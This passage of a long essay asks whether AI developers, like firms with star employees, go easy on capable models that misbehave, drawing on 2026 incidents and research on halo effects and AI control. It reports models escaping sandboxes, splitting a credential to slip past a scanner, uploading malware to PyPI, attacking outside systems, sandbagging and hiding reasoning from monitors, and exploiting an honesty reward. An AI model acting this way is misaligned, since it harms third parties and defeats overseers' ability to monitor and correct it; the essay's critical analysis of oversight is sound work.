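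On two other sets of essays, the result reversed. The median halo among AI judges was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other, while the human raters' figures ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. These figures depend heavily on the method. When the researchers analysed the same human raters separately from the AI judges, the raters' halo was between 0 and 0.26. The researchers therefore warn against comparing halo across studies that use different essays or calibrations, including their own planned comparison. Murphy and colleagues had similar reasons for proposing a moratorium on halo measures in 1993. AI judges probably show some halo, but it is unclear whether they show more than people do.

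One precaution is to ask a judge about each criterion separately, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main tests, so that the judge doesn't give all its scores in a single reading. The precaution can't remove an impression that comes from the work itself, because the judge reads the same polished answer every time.

A famous name may also raise a model's scores. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warns that AI judges may score answers higher when they are labelled "gpt-4", then one of the leading models. This is like a new finance director hearing that Ruth is brilliant before he sees her claims. The survey describes older judges, and newer ones may respond to names differently. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied how seeing information about an earlier evaluation affects judges, and its subtitle states that prior scores "compromise evaluation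 independence". A company can remove both influences fairly easily by hiding names and old scores from the judge, which is much easier than hiding Ruth's sales record from her colleagues.

An answer's style is hard to hide from an LLM judge. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* notes that judges recognize and favour their own writing, and that later research linked this preference to how familiar the text is. A judge might therefore reward an answer for its familiar style. The risk is greatest when a company grades a model with a copy of that model or a closely related one.

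These studies concern the quality of answers, so they don't establish whether a judge that gives a fluent essay an extra point for organization would also overlook a dangerous command in otherwise excellent code.

### Does skill make a system seem honest?

People might also take an AI system's skill as a sign of good character. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users an assistant that displayed either one function or three. Seeing three functions made people think the assistant could do more, but it didn't reliably raise their trust.

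People who rated the assistant as more intelligent also rated it higher on all three kinds of trust in the study, which were ability, benevolence and integrity. As with Thorndike's officers, the correlation doesn't show which judgement influenced the other, and some people may give high ratings to everything. The experiment also varied the features the assistant advertised, not how well it worked, and a programmer could ignore a list of features but still be impressed by a month of good code.

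There is somewhat better evidence that people carry expectations from one task to another. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites research in which people's early experience with a multi-purpose AI system shaped their later expectations, which they revised only cautiously as they moved between tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people do three tasks with the same AI while the researchers control its accuracy at each, a design suited to this question. But accuracy at a second task is still a kind of competence, so this research, like the earlier work on how people generalize from a model's answers, doesn't show whether accuracy makes a system seem honest.

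People also rely on systems they don't trust. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants' trust in delegating to AI was related to how well they understood the work and how they felt about it, but not to how complete or valid the work was. The participant least comfortable with delegating was a designer who lacked the expertise for the task but said of giving it to the AI, "I need to." An observer who saw only that the designer had accepted the AI's judgement might wrongly assume that the designer admired the AI.

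### People who turn against a machine

Some research points the other way. In the 2015 experiments mentioned earlier, people turned against a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The same researchers, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, reported in 2018 that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output even slightly.

The recruiters who overruled an AI they knew to be 85% accurate behaved much as the 2015 experiments would predict, but experienced users of Claude Code did not. They gave the agent more freedom than beginners did, even though they must have seen it make many mistakes, since they often interrupted to correct it. Being able to fix its work may have kept them from abandoning it, which would fit the 2018 result. Users who couldn't stand the mistakes may also have quit before becoming experienced. The 2015 finding seems to describe some situations,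 but it is a poor general rule for how people treat AI.

In their 1997 review, *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse", and said that false alarms commonly cause disuse. Users may likewise turn off an automatic checker that annoys them by blocking too many harmless commands.

Distrust can also spread to systems that did nothing wrong. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* describes a "one bad apple" effect, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. It also cites an experiment in which participants saw one AI system cause harm in a simulated task and then extended their distrust and moral concern to AI systems in general. They did this less with people after seeing a person do the same.

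That experiment comes closest to testing star immunity for AI, and participants judged the system harshly rather than leniently. But they were judging an unfamiliar system in a simulation. They might react differently to a tool that had done half their work for a year.

None of the studies described here tests whether people excuse misconduct by a highly capable AI system more readily than the same misconduct by an average one. Researchers could test this directly by giving programmers a record of an agent that deleted a colleague's files without permission and then reported that it had changed nothing. Half would first watch the agent solve very hard problems, and the others would watch it do average work. The researchers would ask the programmers how serious the deletion was and whether the false report looked deliberate, then count how many of the agent's next 20 actions each programmer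 chose to read. They could also pay some programmers according to how much work they finished with the agent, to see whether any leniency came from admiration or from the money.

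## Have AI developers been lenient with capable models that misbehaved?

A programmer who approves an agent's dangerous command mostly risks her own files, but the company that built the agent decides whether anyone can use it and earns money when people do. That puts the company in much the same position as Ruth's manager. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. Both companies paused valuable work and later resumed most of it with extra safeguards. This could be leniency or sensible repair. We can't tell which from these cases, because none of them includes a less valuable model that did the same thing.

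### Why a useful system is hard to turn down

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith asks why a company would deploy a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its makers didn't intend. He begins by explaining why he doesn't expect companies to deploy systems that are obviously useless or unsafe. Nobody will buy a house-cleaning robot that kills cats, and crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

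He worries about systems that do valuable work and behave well in tests. Tests can't cover every situation a system will encounter after release, so good behaviour in them doesn't establish that it will behave well later. The tests also show how useful the system is, which makes it harder to withhold, especially if a competitor is about to release something similar.

Carlsmith compares such systems to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are smarter than people and will design vaccines or win elections in return for food, but would seize power if they saw a good chance. He thinks that in a pandemic, someone would use the chimps anyway, and that anyone who refused to would fall behind those who used them.

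This argument uses no evidence about employees, but it assumes that AI developers act as companies are said to act with star employees, letting usefulness outweigh signs of danger. Carlsmith allows for both explanations of that behaviour. Developers may misjudge the system because it did well in tests, or they may strongly suspect a problem and deploy it anyway for profit or to stay ahead of a rival. The misjudgement he describes is easier to excuse than a halo effect, because good conduct in tests is better evidence of later good conduct than high sales are of honesty. The evidence about employees gives more support to the self-interest explanation, since brokerage firms seemed to become less willing to dismiss offenders once advisers could take their clients with them.

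Carlsmith's conclusion doesn't require most developers to be lenient, because if many companies can build such systems, one reckless company may be enough. He also notes that drug companies compete fiercely without a race to the bottom on safety, so he treats the effect of competition on AI developers as an empirical question.

### Models that went back to work

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited trial by staff of a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. In one task, the model's instructions were to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The instructions for the public project it was working on were to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox,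 the sealed environment meant to block outside access, and then posted the results publicly.

In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when needed.

OpenAI suspended access to the model. The company wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When it then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. The company restored limited internal access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published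 its account on July 20.

One of the supposedly minor misses was a command to shut down every process the model could stop on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. OpenAI graded the severity itself while wanting the model back, which is a reason to have someone else do the grading. But an impartial company might also have restored access, because there is little reason to withhold a model if the new safeguards work. A comment accompanying *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* paraphrases the company as reserving the right to use models it knows to be misaligned, under tight controls, for safety research. If the paraphrase is fair, OpenAI was following a general policy and didn't need to make an exception for a brilliant model.

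The release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3 is a more difficult case because the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could control this reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

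OpenAI released Astra mainly because it misbehaved less than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misalignment. The evasion had also occurred largely in tests where the model was asked to evade. OpenAI added monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, such as running code. This monitoring uses significant computing power.

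OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports another test, in which a model working on very hard hacking problems could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol attempted this in 56% of tests and Astra in none, when both ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

Critics doubt that this result reflects how Astra would behave outside a test. Transformer, a publication about AI, calls the model "remarkably aware of being evaluated" and warns that it might be pretending to behave. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* raises the same objection to the hacking test. An expense audit has the same problem if Ruth knows which claims the auditors will check.

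The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

Astra, the more capable model, looked better than Sol on the developer's test and worse on the government's. A company that wanted to release Astra would have a motive to rely on the test Astra passed, but a company that believed its own test was more realistic would also rely on it. Both tests removed protections that ordinary customers' versions have, so neither directly measures the risk OpenAI accepted by releasing Astra.

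Anthropic's best-known concession came in February, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy replaces some firm commitments with published risk reports and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets public goals for security and alignment.

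This change is good evidence that competition affects how strict a developer is willing to be, but weak evidence of star immunity, because it applied to future models in general and didn't excuse anything a particular model had done. It resembles a company removing an automatic-dismissal rule from its staff handbook because its competitors don't have one.

### What the companies stopped

Several decisions in 2026 went against the companies' commercial interests. The table lists the main pauses.

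| Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its training tasks, from April | About a month |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models meant for release, in the summer | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training tasks, in the summer | Several weeks, with some still paused on August 31 |
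| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, in September | 11 days |

Pausing reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success, delays the next product. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons for pausing this training in the summer. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that Astra might be able to break into well-protected systems by itself. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the agents had also hacked four other services. OpenAI used the pause to isolate its research computers and extend its monitoring, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

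The September pause followed another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming on October 1, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the rebuilt environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker claim than finding no route at all.

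OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). This is the clearest case of a developer withholding a valuable model because of how it behaved. Reuters was relaying a Wall Street Journal report, though, and a company may find it easier to delay an update when the previous version is still selling well.

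Anthropic paused its higher-risk training after its models broke into outside systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that its test environments had relied largely on a single layer of defence. The company built a classifier that blocks escape attempts in real time, then resumed most of the training.

Two earlier decisions are more informative because the companies made them before these incidents became public. OpenAI suspended the model that had escaped its sandbox. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Honda suggested that firms protect financial advisers less once the public is watching, but publicity can't easily explain either decision. However, we know about both only because the companies later chose to publish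 them.

The pauses are evidence against simple star immunity because they affected the most capable models most. OpenAI required its strictest security for Astra and for models specialized in hacking. That makes sense if skill itself creates the danger. A model that is better at hacking can do more damage when it misbehaves, whereas Ruth's talent for selling doesn't make her false claims any larger.

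The pauses don't show that the companies put safety before profit, because under the cost-benefit rule described earlier, a purely selfish firm would also stop if another attack would cost it more than losing two weeks of training. We also can't tell from the pauses alone whether leniency affected how long they lasted or how much risk the companies accepted when they ended them.

### Taking the model's word for it

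The companies may have been most lenient when they first interpreted their models' behavior. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins and described them as closer to operational failures. An outside contractor had mistakenly left test environments connected to the internet, and Claude, Anthropic's model, had kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic therefore thought Claude had made an honest mistake in attacking real targets.

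Anthropic later withdrew that reading. In its most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the record with clearer signs that it was on the real internet, the model acknowledged more possible harm but usually attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognize that a system was real.

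Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned toward a convenient belief, and that the company shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on the model's statements. Jett's supervisors at Kidder made a similar mistake when they asked him where his profits came from and accepted his answer.

Admiration may not have caused the mistake. Anthropic gave all three models the same charitable reading, including the older Claude Opus 4.7. In the later assessment, it judged Mythos 5 the most severely, although an internal model of about the same ability got a milder verdict and eventually stopped its attack. But Anthropic found that a monitor reading Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the incident because it would have been convinced that the environment was simulated. A capable model might therefore escape blame by giving better excuses, even if nobody especially admires it.

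The evidence on what Anthropic did with Mythos 5 afterwards is mixed. On August 31, partners still had access to a version without cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic was writing safety practices for those partners. In its later assessment, the company argued that the behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That may be right, but Ruth's manager could excuse her in the same way, by saying that she pads claims only when she travels.

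OpenAI also missed a warning. In early July its agents were sharing ways to reach the internet on a message board they had improvised inside the company's systems. After the agents caused an outage, OpenAI blocked one route, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected software and resumed the tests. The attack on Hugging Face followed about a week later. OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the incident that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The security team seems to have treated the outage as a fault to repair, much as Hawes attributed Leeson's odd figures to poor book-keeping.

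Anthropic was slow to look for misbehavior by its models. In a letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar criticized it for leaving an April break-in undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and it later discovered a fourth break-in, from January. This was poor oversight, but it would count as star immunity only if Anthropic had checked its less capable models more closely.

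### What would a fair comparison look like?

A fair test would compare how the same people judge the same misbehaviour in a more valuable and a less valuable model. Two of the tests described above do part of this. OpenAI put Sol and Astra through the same hacking problems. Anthropic recreated a situation like the one in the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But these tests measure only the models' behaviour, so they don't show whether a company responds differently to models that behave equally badly.

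Real incidents rarely let us compare a capable model with a less capable one that misbehaved in the same way. OpenAI's earlier models stopped at the edge of the sandbox, partly because they couldn't find a way through. If a company punishes only the model that escaped, we can't tell whether it is strict with capable models or strict about escapes.

Even comparing models that misbehave equally often could make a company look lenient when it isn't. Suppose two models delete customers' files at the same rate. Each uses $5 million of computing a month, and a monitor that makes either one safe would add 20%, or $1 million. The first model brings in $200 million a month and the second brings in $5.5 million. With the monitor, the first still makes a profit of $194 million, but the second loses $500,000. The company therefore keeps the first and retires the second, even though it requires the same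 level of safety from both.

The comparison should therefore be of how much risk the company accepts after adding safeguards. A company could give its safety staff matched incident reports and the proposed fixes, with the models' names and earnings hidden, and ask whether each model should return to use. Senior managers who knew the earnings would then decide the same cases. As with human stars, if only the managers were lenient, that would suggest self-interest. If safety staff were lenient after learning only how capable a model was, that would suggest a halo effect.

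Without such a test, the answer depends heavily on which cases are chosen. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of the accounts used here and decided which incidents to describe. Other developers may have had similar incidents and published less. A company's decision not to release a model doesn't settle the question either. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a model more capable than Mythos 5, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company has no plans to ship it. That could be caution, but a company might also withhold a model because it costs too much to run.

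These incidents are also milder than the ones Carlsmith had in mind. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the tasks they were given. A developer might reasonably repair a model that cheats at a hacking exercise but refuse to keep one that tries to gain power for itself.

### How a model differs from Ruth

A developer that withdraws a model may lose customers, who can switch to a competitor the same afternoon, even though the model can't resign and take them with it as Ruth could. The developer may also lose ground in research if its engineers use the model to build the next one.

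A developer can retrain a model that misbehaves, which is a middle option between withdrawing it and tolerating the misbehaviour. Anthropic returned Mythos Preview to its state from three days earlier. A manager can send Ruth on an ethics course, but can't reset her in this way or replay her weekend with a clearer expense policy to see whether she would still have charged the hotel. Rerunning Mythos 5 let Anthropic test an excuse it had initially accepted, so developers should be able to correct some kinds of misjudgement better than managers can.

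Retraining may hide the problem instead of solving it. Carlsmith warns that penalizing a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. He also expects more capable systems to predict better which misbehaviour people will catch, so incidents could become rarer without the systems becoming safer. This risk makes Astra's harder-to-monitor reasoning more worrying than it would be in a model with a long record of good behaviour outside tests.

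A decision about a model also applies to every copy of it. If a model does ten million tasks a day and does something seriously harmful in one of every ten million, the developer should expect about one such event a day. An employee with the same failure rate who did 20 tasks a day would cause one every 2,000 working years, on average. So a failure rate that would be negligible in an employee may be far too high in a model. A successful repair also reaches every copy at once, which makes repair more attractive for a model than for one employee.

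### Rules, evaluators and auditors

If self-interest is the problem, companies need to limit how much say the people who profit from a model have over it. Three remedies are meant to do this.

Developers can guard against leniency by setting thresholds before anyone knows how much a particular model will earn. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical level must have safeguards while it is still in development, whether or not the company plans to release it. This rule is in force, and OpenAI applied it to Astra in August, when it tightened its controls because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level.

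But the thresholds measure what a model can do rather than how it has behaved, so they don't specify a penalty for escaping a sandbox. Someone also has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership can approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. In Bellizzi and Hasty's experiment, managers favoured top sellers even when a punishment was prescribed, and a company's leaders have more freedom than those managers did because they can rewrite the rule, as Anthropic did in February.

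A rule that treats a serious alert as real unless staff can show otherwise may be more useful. Since August, OpenAI's on-call teams have had 30 minutes to establish that an alert of the most serious kind from its monitoring is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. Barings, by contrast, kept sending Leeson money despite doubts about his figures.

The second remedy is to embed outside evaluators in the company, where they can see incidents that it might not publish. The news agency ANI reported in September that Anthropic had committed to this and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match it. Some outside reviews have begun, although they are narrower than permanent oversight. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's break-ins. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and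 employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic must consent to any extension, though the company says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also carried out a pilot review at OpenAI. According to The Straits Times, they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes when they published on October 22. OpenAI had resumed training three weeks earlier. Outside evaluators can therefore find problems that a company has missed, but this doesn't give them the power to keep a model out of use.

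The third remedy is an external auditor. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Its value will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on whether anyone has to act on the findings, since Leeson kept his powers at Barings even though its auditors objected to them.
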